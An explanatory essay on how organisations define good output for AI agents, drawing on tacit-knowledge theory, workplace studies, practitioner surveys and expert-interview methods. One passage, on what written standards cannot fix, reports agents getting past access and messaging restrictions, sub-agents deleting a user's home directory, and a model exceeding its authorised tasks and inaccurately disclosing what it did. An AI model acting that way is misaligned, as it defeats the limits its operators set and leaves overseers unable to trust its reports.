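# Defining good output for AI agents: procedures, tacit knowledge and evaluation standards in organisations

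## What a quality standard for an agent is

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over several steps using tools such as databases or payment systems. A chatbot asked about a phone bill only produces text, whereas an agent can open the account, compare the bill with the price the customer signed up for, post a refund and write to the customer. Companies that hand recurring work to agents therefore need to define exactly what counts as doing it well, which they could leave vague while people did the work.

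Most organisations already have some written guidance for their work. A procedure, or standard operating procedure (SOP), is an organisation's written instructions for doing recurring work. A quality standard is an explicit statement of what acceptable work is. People use it first to instruct the agent and then to judge its work. The smallest unit of a standard is a criterion, a single checkable statement about a piece of work, such as "states the correct refund amount". A rubric is a set of criteria with a rule for combining them into a verdict or score. The grader is the person or other AI model that applies the criteria.

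A grader who reads only the agent's final message misses most of the work. The trace is fuller evidence because it includes all the agent's messages, its tool calls (requests to other software, such as a billing database) and the results. For example, an agent may guess the right refund without opening the bill. The final message would be correct, but the trace would contain no sign that the agent had opened the bill. Such a run is a false pass, meaning that it reaches the right result but breaks a requirement on how to reach it.

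### An invented case

A hypothetical broadband company receives 400 billing complaints a week and uses an agent to handle them. The agent can credit a customer's account with up to $50 without approval. The company's written procedure has only one line about credits it does not strictly owe: "offer a goodwill credit where appropriate".

People can work with that line. Someone who has answered complaints for six years can tell that a customer the company billed twice for the same month and then kept on hold for an hour should probably get a credit, and that a customer who writes every month asking for money off probably shouldn't. The agent has only the line and the limit, which caps the loss from one bad decision but doesn't establish who should get a credit. It could credit $50 to everybody, giving away $20,000 a week, or credit nobody, and either way it would comply with the text.

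### Instructing and judging

The agent uses the standard before the work is done, when it has only the customer's message and whatever its tools return, so the standard must specify what to look up, what to weigh and when to stop. The grader uses it afterwards, with the finished work, the trace and sometimes facts that arrived later, and needs wording precise enough that a second grader would reach the same verdict.

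A sentence in a quality standard can work well for the agent and badly for the grader, or the reverse. "Check the last three bills before replying" is a clear instruction, but a grader can use it as a criterion only with access to the agent's trace, because a reply written after checking can look exactly like one written without checking. "The customer does not complain about the same charge again within 30 days" is easy to check against the records, but it doesn't help the agent with the case at hand, and the easiest way to satisfy it is to credit everyone. Some criteria must stay out of the instructions altogether. For example, if the grader has the figure that the agent should work out for a test case, say $23.40, giving it to the agent would ruin the test.

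The company might try to avoid these difficulties by supplying ten well-handled complaints instead of rules. Michael Polanyi, who gave tacit knowledge its name, argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that defining a word by pointing at instances leaves a gap, which the learner has to bridge by an intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher was unable to tell him. An agent given ten examples has to bridge that gap. So does every grader who works from the same ten, and two graders may infer different standards from them.

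"Offer a goodwill credit where appropriate" fails in both uses because the decision depends on what "appropriate" means, which staff know but have not written down.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is what people can do or recognise but have not put into words, and sometimes cannot. Polanyi's first example was a cyclist who knows how to ride, and in some sense knows how to perform each small muscular act that keeps her upright, but can't say what those acts are and may be quite wrong about them. He explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person has focal awareness of the whole performance and subsidiary awareness of the particulars she relies on, and she can't be aware of the same particular in both ways at once. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misplays the stroke.

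Recognition works the same way. In Polanyi's day, the British police built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but still used the result as only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but the list is no use to a student until she has learnt to apply it at the bedside. A complaints handler who senses from two lines of a message that a customer is about to leave is probably using this kind of skill. If a manager asks her which words gave it away, her answer may be incomplete or wrong.

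Polanyi wrote that motion studies can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and that trainers can use the findings. But he considered such studies always incomplete, because a pupil who has learnt the separate acts must still find the knack of combining them.

Polanyi's best-known sentence on tacit knowledge, "we can know more than we can tell", came later, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). The idea is harder to define than it looks. *Tacit knowledge* (2020), an essay on the idea, notes that Polanyi readily admitted this, and suggests defining the tacit negatively, as whatever is not "tellable". The difficulty is then to define "tellable", since something may go untold because nobody asked or because no words could express it.

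### Whether tacit knowledge can become text

Management writers mostly learned about tacit knowledge through Ikujiro Nonaka, who took a more hopeful view of it. In *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation* (1994), Nonaka quotes Polanyi's sentence and contrasts explicit knowledge, which people can pass on in formal, systematic language, with tacit knowledge, which is personal, grows out of action in a particular setting and is hard to state formally. Tacit knowledge includes craft know-how and people's mental models of how things are and how they ought to be.

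Nonaka argued that organisations create knowledge by converting tacit and explicit knowledge in four ways. Apprentices learn tacit knowledge from a master by observation, imitation and practice (socialisation). People also merge existing documents into new ones (combination) and absorb explicit knowledge by acting on it (internalisation). Anyone writing a quality standard is attempting the fourth, externalisation, which makes tacit knowledge explicit. Nonaka thought that groups do this through dialogue, often starting with a metaphor that they refine into an analogy and then a model.

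A prominent example of tacit knowledge comes from *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (Nonaka and Takeuchi, 1995), and *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* (Tsoukas, 2002) reproduces it at length. Engineers at the Japanese firm Matsushita had a prototype bread machine whose bread was not good enough. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel and, after repeated failures, learned to knead. The baker could not explain his technique systematically, and at first neither could she. She eventually gave the engineers the phrase "twisting stretch", along with requests to make the propeller move faster or more strongly. After a year of trial and error, they had added ribs inside the case to hold the dough back as the propeller turned, and the machine's bread matched the quality of the bread she had learned to make.

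Nonaka and Takeuchi count this as tacit knowledge made explicit. Haridimos Tsoukas, an organisation theorist, thinks they misread Polanyi, and bases his argument on the two kinds of awareness. The particulars of a skill have meaning for the baker only while she relies on them to knead. If she inspects them, she stops kneading and starts thinking about kneading, a different activity with its own tacit particulars. Tanaka could put the technical part of her skill into rules, but she could show the rest only in the bread. Tsoukas therefore rejects the idea that tacit knowledge is just knowledge nobody has articulated yet. He still thinks skilled people can usefully talk about their work. Remarks like "look at this" or "compare this to that" can help practitioners notice again what they had stopped seeing, and he attributes "twisting stretch" to talk of that kind.

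Others share the complaint. *Tacit Knowledge Revisited* examined some 60 papers from three knowledge-management journals, found that they often misinterpreted Polanyi, and suggested that some of the people citing him may not have read him. Nonaka has kept the idea of conversion but accepts that it has limits. *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, by Nonaka and von Krogh (2009), places tacit and explicit knowledge on a continuum. They write that people can bring to mind knowledge nearer the explicit end, but not most details of their own skills. They also cite Rodrigo Ribeiro and Harry Collins, who argued in 2007 that the baker's tacit knowledge had been neither put into words nor built into the bread machine.

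Polanyi's 1962 paper partly supports both sides. He wrote that all understanding is tacit, even the understanding of a plain statement, so no knowledge can be fully explicit. He also wrote that a person can make knowing less tacit by attending to the particulars, and to that extent replaces tacit knowing with explicit inference. Tsoukas seems to be right about what Polanyi meant. But Matsushita's machine did make good bread, and a company that writes a standard for an agent is in much the same position as Matsushita. It doesn't need all of the expert's skill if it has a description good enough to work from and somebody able to judge the result. It still needs that person because a description like "twisting stretch" was enough for the engineers to build from, but not enough for anyone to grade a loaf by.

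In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins, a sociologist of science, later distinguished knowledge that can be written down from knowledge that can't. He begins with what he calls relational tacit knowledge, which is unspoken only because people keep it back, assume everyone knows it, or have never been asked. For example, the broadband company's staff may all know that one price-rise letter quoted a wrong figure, and that any customer who cites it gets the difference back. Someone could write that down in an afternoon.

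Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, like a cyclist's balance. It can be written down, but the written version often doesn't help a person. Polanyi's rule for staying on a bicycle, which Tsoukas quotes, is that for a given angle of unbalance, the curvature of each turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. No one learns to ride from this rule, though a machine might well use it. Collins attributes the obstacle to human bodies and brains.

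Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in that community. Cycling through traffic requires it, because what counts as pushing in differs between cities. Knowing what customers and colleagues would consider a decent gesture after a botched bill requires it too. A writer can record examples and the principle they seem to follow at the time, but Collins saw no way to write all of this knowledge down or to build a machine that would absorb it. He was writing before current language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text that communities have written, and it is unsettled how much of this knowledge they learn from it.

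Recent evidence suggests that an outsider can sometimes describe what an expert can't. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used conversations between maths tutors and children in the first to fifth grades, each ending in a child's mistake. They had the language model GPT-4o study how expert and novice tutors had replied and write out the experts' decision steps. People with no experience of tutoring maths then received either this guidance or a three-step guide that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. Those given the model's guidance came closer to the experts' scores.

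The result calls for some caution because GPT-4o did scoring as well as writing, although the team compared its ratings with those of experienced human tutors. One version of its guidance could also have more than three steps, and Cho and colleagues list a flexible format among the conditions for success, so part of the advantage may come from length. If the result holds up, though, someone may be able to put a useful part of a judgement into words even when the expert who made it cannot explain it.

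### The procedure and the work

The difficulty so far has been one person's skill, but researchers who studied workplaces found a similar gap between the official account of a job and what a whole group of people did. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) applies that research to AI systems. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans are resources for action and do not determine it in detail. A canoeist may plan a route down the rapids, but once in the water she has to respond to the current. Julian Orr found that the technicians who repaired Xerox's photocopiers improvised their diagnoses and told one another war stories about difficult cases, which preserved what the official documentation had missed. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid concluded more broadly that the way people work can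 differ fundamentally from their manuals, training programmes and job descriptions, and that the work often depends on what people learn through its unofficial part.

A company about to deploy an agent may have a procedure that appears to work because staff depart from it. A manager who gives the agent that procedure in good faith gives it only the official account of the work. Li and Zhao give the example of a complaints policy that calls for empathy with an upset customer before any talk of a solution. Staff have seen repeated empathy make things worse with a customer who wanted a refund figure, but nobody wrote that case down. An AI system working from the policy has to infer the exception, and when it infers wrongly, people may blame its lack of common sense even though the company never told it about the exception.

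Li and Zhao present this as an argument and a method for others to test, and they acknowledge that limits in the models also cause failures. Their diagnosis fits the older fieldwork well. A company can learn how many of its agent's mistakes the diagnosis explains only by examining its own cases.

A new employee gets the same inadequate procedure and usually copes. She sits next to someone experienced, hears how he handles a double billing, and asks whether he would give a credit on the one in front of her. She learns things that staff know but have never had reason to say, and by watching them work she also learns some of what they couldn't explain if she asked. In Polanyi's account, which Tsoukas quotes, an apprentice who imitates a master picks up rules that the master doesn't know he follows. She also gets things wrong, sees a colleague wince, and adjusts. Nonaka says on-the-job training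 uses the same principle as apprenticeship, and he thinks it is extremely hard to share another person's thinking without some shared experience.

The agent has only its instructions, the customer's message and the results of its tool calls, with no colleague to turn to. Where these leave a gap, it falls back on patterns from its training, which cover what companies in general tend to do about goodwill credits but not what this company does. It can stop and ask only if its designers provide an escalation rule, which states when the agent must hand a case to a person and what that person must decide. Li and Zhao point out that "complex cases go to a human" achieves little because it leaves "complex" undefined. They prefer a rule that names the missing fact, such as escalating when it is unclear whether the customer wants acknowledgement or a concrete remedy. The person who receives the case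 then knows what to find out.

Correction also works differently for an agent. A new employee remembers a colleague's wince, but an agent will handle the next complaint as it handled the last unless somebody records the lesson where the agent will read it. Li and Zhao observe that organisations often record such lessons as one more prohibition, without asking what the agent had failed to distinguish. Staff may also keep quiet about the exceptions they know, particularly if a written record of failures would name them. The agent applies its reading of "appropriate" to every case it takes. A new employee with a mistaken idea of goodwill credits might mishandle a dozen complaints before a colleague noticed, while the agent at the invented company could make the same mistake on 400 in its first week.

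## Finding out whether the standard is what is missing

When an agent gets a case wrong, a missing standard is only one possible reason. The company may have stated the standard wrongly or let it go out of date. The agent may have failed to follow a clear instruction or been given two that conflict. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a company that guesses the cause can make things worse, for example by adding to instructions that the agent already fails to follow.

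### Sorting the failures

To find the cause, a reviewer can take one failed run and read its trace next to the instructions the agent had at the time. She decides what the agent should have done, then looks for a written line that required it. If she finds none, nobody stated the standard. If she finds one and the agent obeyed it, the line is wrong. If the agent disobeyed it, she checks whether it was obeying another line, which would mean the two conflict. She should conclude that the agent failed to follow its instructions only after ruling that out.

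Reviewers often reveal an unstated standard when they justify a correction with something that isn't in any document. Suppose the broadband company's agent gives a $20 goodwill credit to a customer who has asked for money off in each of the past seven months. The reviewer objects at once that "we don't do that for people who write every month". But the only instruction in the procedure is to offer a credit "where appropriate", and the agent thought this one was. The remedy is to get the rule from the staff who know it and write it down.

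An outdated standard produces failures that look alike and often begin on a particular date. Suppose the procedure lists the late-payment fee as $12, but the company cut it to $8 in March. The agent now refunds $4 too much whenever it refunds a fee charged by mistake. Staff may never have noticed the old figure because they read the fee from the customer's bill. The company should correct the figure and make someone responsible for updating it when the fee changes.

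The criteria can also be wrong and make good work look bad. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who build software engineering agents. One said that teams judge agents by whatever tests already exist, although the agent may have found a better solution or the tests may be out of date. If experienced staff prefer an answer that the grader failed, the reviewer should suspect the criterion.

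Sometimes the instruction is clear to any reader and the trace shows that the agent had it, but the agent still didn't follow it, often on only some runs. For example, the procedure may require the agent to open the last three bills before replying, and the agent does so in 45 of 50 attempts at the same complaint. The reviewer should first check that the agent could have complied. If the billing database returned an error, the problem is access, and rewriting the instruction won't fix it. If the agent could have opened the bills, better wording might help a little, but it is more dependable to have the software fetch them before the agent starts, or block the reply until the agent has opened them.

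When two standards conflict, reviewers may disagree about a run, each citing a written standard, and fixing one kind of failure may cause another. The company might tell its agent to settle every complaint in a single reply, but also to credit an outage only after the network team has confirmed it, which takes two days. The agent must then either credit the customer before the outage is confirmed or miss the single-reply target. Somebody with authority over both standards has to decide which takes priority and write it down. Otherwise the agent will decide, perhaps differently from one complaint to the next.

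Reviewers can misjudge a cause, so the company should test its diagnosis. Rewriting a procedure can improve an agent's work without a change of model, so the company can add the missing line, leave everything else alone and run the same cases again. If the failures persist, the missing line was probably not the cause. The company should run each case several times, because one of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees got different scores from two runs of the same model and software. It should also check that the provider has not updated the model between runs, because Lyu and colleagues found that updates can alter an agent's behaviour even when the team has changed nothing.

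Suppose reviewers at the company sort 60 failures this way and find that 26 come from unstated standards, 9 from wrong or outdated ones, 17 from instructions the agent didn't follow and 8 from conflicts. Unstated standards are the largest group, but writing them all down would still leave more than half of the failures.

### Who says it is the hardest part

People who write about agents often make a stronger claim, that defining good output is the hardest part of deploying them safely. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar claim, that the hardest part of deploying an agent is "knowing whether the agent works". This refers to evaluation in general, but evaluating an agent requires some idea of what working means. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026) goes further and claims that tacit knowledge is most of what makes organisations effective. It cites well-known management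 books, which are good evidence that tacit knowledge matters but don't measure how much of it there is.

Both papers also offer a remedy. *Corporate Language Model* proposes a system for capturing a company's knowledge, and Lu and colleagues propose a method for turning a company's requirements into tests. Several of the people behind *AlphaEval* work at MiraclePlus, a start-up accelerator, or at AI companies such as LangCore and HunterAI. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Agents in Production* that consulting reports on agents focus on organisational readiness, which consultancies can charge to improve. It is hard to measure how much of the claim comes from people with something to sell, but the boldest versions here come from people promoting a remedy.

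Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products and found that about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria and about 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products. But 70% relied on developers to do the testing as a side task, so some of that low confidence may come from a shortage of time rather than from missing criteria.

### Five accurate tools that disappointed a hospital

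Academic researchers with no system to promote found a similar problem in a hospital. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) followed 23 managers in the diagnostic radiology department of a major US hospital from January to November 2019, as they decided whether to adopt AI tools. Most of the managers also worked as radiologists. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings, carried out 22 interviews and read more than 150 articles about diagnostic AI.

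They concentrated on five tools, all of them image classifiers rather than agents. Developers train and test such a tool on images that already have an answer, called a ground-truth label, which often comes from an expert. They usually report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1.

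| Tool | Task | Stated accuracy | Outcome at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Estimate a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Went forward |
| Brain tumour | Outline three regions of a tumour on an MRI scan | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 (a measure similar to AUC) | Went forward |
| Chest triage | Sort chest X-rays by disease so that urgent ones come first | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one | Went forward |
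| Mammogram | Mark abnormal regions as malignant or benign | 0.93 | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | Classify a lesion that a doctor has marked | 0.88 | Unclear |

The managers then ran pilots, comparing each tool's output mainly with the judgement of the hospital's own experts. None of the tools met their expectations. "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it," said one manager about the brain-tumour tool.

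The managers looked for reasons and found that the developers' labels left out much of what radiologists do. The experts who labelled mammograms had looked only at the current image, to keep the comparison with the tool fair. In practice, radiologists consider it malpractice not to look at a patient's earlier images. The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped pictures and did not use clinical facts that doctors thought very important. Lebovitz and colleagues call the labels know-what, the conclusions experts reach, and distinguish them from know-how, the practices experts use to become sure enough to reach those conclusions.

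The managers also began to doubt their own standards. They put their senior neuroradiologist's outline of a tumour on the screen and found patchy areas in it. One said the outline was acceptable under their protocol, but that the protocol might not be a good standard. Another said, "There's no gold standard." For bone age, doctors use different atlases even within one hospital, and the managers didn't know how closely their own experts agreed.

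Three tools went forward anyway. The managers thought their existing method of measuring brain tumours was horrible, and they could accept a triage tool that marked too many X-rays as urgent because radiologists would still read them all. They had learned to ask what each tool was for and which mistakes they could tolerate.

The study shows that a tool's output can closely match its labels and still disappoint the people who do the work. It is weaker evidence that missing know-how caused all the disappointment. A tool that marks half the scalp as part of a tumour has failed by almost any standard, and the managers noted that its training images were much cleaner than the ones they saw every day. The makers of the two breast tools also took many of their labels from biopsies, which are better evidence than one expert's opinion. The hospital's pilots, however, relied on a single radiologist's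 judgement for most breast cases.

The broadband company could make a similar mistake by testing its agent against old complaints and the credits staff gave. The records would include the amount of each credit, but probably not what the handler had looked up or why she chose that amount. Levina, Lebovitz and Lifshitz-Assaf later warned business leaders in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* that relying on the headline figures in sales materials often leads to disappointing or even risky deployments.

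### What people who build agents report

The evidence from Pan and colleagues is broader and concerns agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, then focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 31 who answered the question on evaluation, 74% used human checking, 52% used another model as a grader and 42% used fixed rules, with many combining methods. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions.

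When Pan and colleagues asked about obstacles, 11 of the 29 people who answered (38%) ranked "core technical performance" first, more than chose any other category. This is at most weak evidence against the claim, because the sample is small and none of the five categories was defining good output. The nearest was probably system integration and validation, which grouped testing with security and connections to old software. Someone whose agent behaved inconsistently because nobody had told it what to do could reasonably have chosen core technical performance.

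Seven of the 20 teams interviewed lacked adequate test sets, so they relied on expert review while they built their own. Builders of coding agents can at least run the code to see whether it works, but a team with an AI agent for insurance learned about mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

Lyu and colleagues' study is newer but covers only software engineering. They interviewed 20 practitioners from 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed another 80. Eighteen of the 20 said they had no trustworthy sign that an agent's output was good. Tests could show that code worked, but not that it was easy to maintain or that its author had "taste", which one interviewee considered the main difference between an exceptional senior developer and a strong graduate. Interviewees also said that the reasons behind old design decisions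 often existed only in the heads of developers, whom a colleague could ask but an agent could not.

Software is one of the easiest kinds of work to check automatically, so if the people who build it struggle to say what good output is, a company that judges apologies and goodwill credits will probably struggle more. But the result doesn't show which obstacles matter most. Fifteen of the interviewees worked at large technology companies, and the researchers chose the six challenges they reported in detail partly because these added something new to existing research.

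*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reached a more mixed conclusion from interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. It found four recurring barriers: company information was scattered across too many places, models did poorly on proprietary material, their output was unpredictable, and confidentiality restricted which information the models could access. The researchers also argue that giving an agent more information doesn't establish that its output is acceptable. The companies still relied on people to judge that, and those people had more and more output to check.

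### What a written standard cannot fix

Some failures remain after a company has written a good standard. Lu and colleagues built 94 tasks from the work of seven companies and developed the grading criteria with experts. The best combination of model and agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. Stronger models have come out since. The researchers also deliberately kept some of the vagueness of real requests, so part of the shortfall may come from standards that the agent never saw. But the same model scored only 53.45 on the same tasks and criteria in another company's software, and unseen standards can't explain that 11-point gap. *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews other technical limits, including agents that lose track of long interactions, fail to adjust a plan when conditions change, or choose the wrong tool.

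When an agent lacks access to information, the resulting mistakes can look like poor judgement. One person interviewed by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues thought it unfair to compare agents with developers because the agents didn't have all the information. Confidentiality can add to the problem by forcing a company to run a smaller model on its own computers, which is usually less capable than a large one in the cloud. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), based on interviews with 19 practitioners, likewise attributes current difficulties with evaluation to fundamental characteristics of language models rather than poor practice.

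Wording alone can't solve security problems either. Of the deployed systems for which Pan and colleagues had an answer, 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive data. Teams mostly managed the risk by restricting what agents could do, though one found that its agent could get around access rules when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. Lyu and colleagues heard of an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way past a restriction on broadcasting messages. In another incident, thousands of sub-agents lost their instructions when their context overflowed, and deleted a user's home directory. In the survey, 81% said it was effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, for example by intercepting tool calls or requiring a person's permission.

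A recent decision by OpenAI shows the same difficulty at the level of the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the company had dropped a planned October release after internal tests. The model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI had a standard for this behaviour, and the model fell short of it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported that the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to balance persistence with staying in scope. So the company faced a conflict between two aims as well as a model that exceeded its limits. But it could hold the model back only because it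 had decided what staying in scope meant and tested for it.

The evidence supports the claim that many teams can't reliably tell whether their agent's work is good, and that unwritten standards are one important reason. It doesn't establish that defining good work is the hardest part. The only ranking of obstacles, from Pan and colleagues, didn't include unwritten standards as an option, and interviews can show that a problem is common without showing that it is worse than others. For an agent with access to payments or private data, getting it to respect a limit may well be harder than writing the limit. The company still has to write the limit early, because until then it can't tell how often the agent exceeds it.

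### Limits that nobody set

This is why an unstated standard is a safety problem as well as a quality problem. Suppose the broadband company never said whether its agent's $50 limit applies to each credit, each complaint or each customer. A customer complains on Monday and gets $40. He writes again about the same bill on Tuesday and gets another $40. The billing system checks each credit separately against the $50 limit and accepts both, so neither appears on the weekly list of credits over the limit. A manager who happens to read the trace may feel uneasy about the second credit, but she can't point to a rule that the agent broke.

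Permissions, alarms and audits depend on somebody having decided what the agent must not do. Without that decision, they can work as designed and still let through actions the company would have wanted to stop. A false pass is just as hard to spot if nobody wrote down how the agent was supposed to reach its result.

People can sometimes notice harm without having set a limit beforehand. For example, the finance team may eventually ask why goodwill credits have doubled. But by then the agent may have handled thousands of complaints, and the company would still have to decide which credits were wrong. Some harm is also hard to undo, such as sending one customer's address to another.

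A company that hasn't settled its standards can reduce the risk by restricting the agent first. Six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave their agents read-only access, so the agent could look things up or suggest an action, but a person had to carry it out. This makes the agent less useful, and somebody still has to choose the restrictions. But if the broadband company allows only one credit per complaint for now, the system will refuse a second $40 credit and pass the case to a manager, who will have to decide what the $50 limit was meant to cover.

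## Drawing out what experienced staff know

When a procedure doesn't explain how to decide on goodwill credits, the simplest way to fill the gap is to ask a good handler how she decides and write down what she says. Her answer will probably be sincere but leave out much of what the AI agent needs.

Programmers ran into this problem when they built expert systems, a form of AI that companies took up widely in the 1980s. An expert system applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules to problems such as diagnosing infections. To get the rules, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on some cases, showed the specialist its mistakes and then interviewed him again. This took so long, and specialists found it so hard to explain their reasoning, that researchers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Language models can follow instructions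 in ordinary English, so nobody has to translate the expert's words into formal rules, but somebody still has to help the expert put what he knows into words.

### How much experts leave out

Some of the best measurements of what experts leave out come from surgery, where researchers can compare a surgeon's description with a list of the steps an operation requires. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, and five did so with visual aids and surgical instruments to hand. The researchers interviewed the tenth, chosen at random, using cognitive task analysis, a structured way of questioning experts about what they notice and decide. The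 surgeons who described the procedure from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Having the instruments to hand helped, but the structured interview produced a more complete and accurate description than the other nine surgeons gave.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it and checked what they said against a list of 46 steps. On average the experts omitted 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions and 3.6 of the 5 decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. In later interviews, the same experts described 44% of the steps unprompted and still only 66% after structured questions.

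In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, Yates, Feldon and Clark estimate that experts leave out about 70% of decisions when they describe complex tasks. The estimate rests on small studies of surgeons, which are weak evidence for so general a claim. The list in the cricothyrotomy study contained only five decisions, and the researchers drew it up by interviewing three more surgeons with the same method they were testing, so any step the method can't reach would be missing from the list. Complaint handlers may leave out more or less than surgeons do.

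Which parts of a task experts leave out probably matters more than the percentage they leave out. As practice makes a skill automatic, experts stop noticing parts of it. In the cricothyrotomy study, they left out a larger share of the decisions than of the actions. A complaints handler who says "I check the bill, apologise and give them something if they deserve it" has described three actions but not how to decide whether a customer deserves something, which is the decision the agent can't make.

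### Better ways to ask

In a think-aloud session, the expert does real work while saying whatever passes through her mind. The interviewer might give a complaint handler ten old cases with the outcomes removed, and record her voice and screen. He says little beyond "keep talking" when she goes quiet, and avoids asking why, because she would compose reasons instead of reporting what she notices. Afterwards he divides the transcript into short pieces and labels each one, for example "checks payment history" or "rejects a credit". A second person independently labels a sample to check whether the two sets of labels agree.

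When an experienced employee talks through her work as she does it, the order of her steps is often the most useful finding. She may open the customer's contact history before she has finished reading the message, which no procedure mentions. But she can't report what she does automatically, talking may change how she works, and she can't use this method while a customer is on the phone.

In the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues published in 1989, the interviewer asks an expert for a difficult past case in which her experience made a difference. She tells the story without interruption. He then tells it back to her, and together they put the events on a timeline and mark each point where she could have acted differently. They return to each point, and he asks what she saw, what she expected to happen and what else she considered. Finally, he asks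 hypothetical questions, such as whether she would have given the credit if the customer had joined two months ago, or what a new colleague would have done.

Suppose a handler describes giving $40 to a customer who wrote politely about a $6 overcharge. On the second pass, she remembers that it was his third letter about the error and that the first two replies had promised a correction. She gave him the $40 because of the broken promises, which she hadn't mentioned in her first account. The method is good at finding such cues, and *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* mentions its use with expert nurses in neonatal intensive care. Its weaknesses are that people tidy up their memories once they know how a case ended, and that memorable cases are often unusual.

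Cognitive task analysis covers both of these techniques and several others. An analyst usually reads the existing documents, divides the task into steps and questions several experts separately about each step. The analyst then merges their answers and asks another expert to correct the result, as Clark and colleagues did with an eleventh surgeon. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* describes a thorough version, in which interviewers ask about missing information, good and bad performance, and errors at every step. This typically involves more than 15 experts and takes roughly three to six months.

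A company won't spend six months clarifying one vague line about goodwill credits in its procedures. Militello (2026) describes a lighter method, applied cognitive task analysis, which she helped develop in the 1990s for people who have never studied cognitive psychology. The expert breaks the job into a few broad steps and identifies which steps need judgement. The interviewer then asks only about those steps, with questions such as what a newcomer tends to miss.

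Some evidence suggests that drawing out expert knowledge improves training. The neonatal paper cites a meta-analysis in which teaching based on cognitive task analysis had a large effect, 0.87 standard deviations. But Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that earlier studies did not separate the effect of the content's source from that of the lesson design, so some of the benefit may have come from better lesson design.

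The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in 1955, gets at distinctions that people use without naming them. The interviewer shows the expert three cases and asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third. Given a double billing, an outage and a customer who asks for money off every month, a handler might say that "the first two are our mistake, and he's trying his luck". Her answer gives a scale that runs from the company's mistake to the customer's own doing. The interviewer swaps in other cases until she stops producing new scales, and then asks her to rate every case on every scale. An invented grid for the broadband company might look like this:

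| Handler's scale, from 1 to 5 | Billed twice, an hour on hold | Two-day outage | Missed a payment, wants the fee back | Monthly request for money off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our mistake (1) to customer's own doing (5) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Seldom asks (1) to asks every month (5) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Calm (1) to furious (5) | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Credit she would give | $20 | $20 | $0 | $0 |

This handler might have said in an interview that she looks after upset customers. But in the grid, the angriest customer gets nothing and a calm one gets $20. Her credits follow the company's mistakes exactly. Four cases are too few to prove how she decides, but they give the interviewer something specific to ask her about. Li and Zhao note that developers of expert systems liked the technique enough to build programs that interviewed experts this way. The technique works less well when a decision depends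 on the order of events, because a grid has no timeline.

### Pairing a case that worked with one that failed

These methods produce transcripts, timelines and grids, which somebody must still turn into a rule. Li and Zhao's method, O-I-B-A-R (open, is, but, action, result), is meant to produce a rule directly. They acknowledge that it draws on Kelly, the critical decision method and Patrick Winston, who showed in 1970 that a program could learn a concept from "near misses", examples that just fail to qualify.

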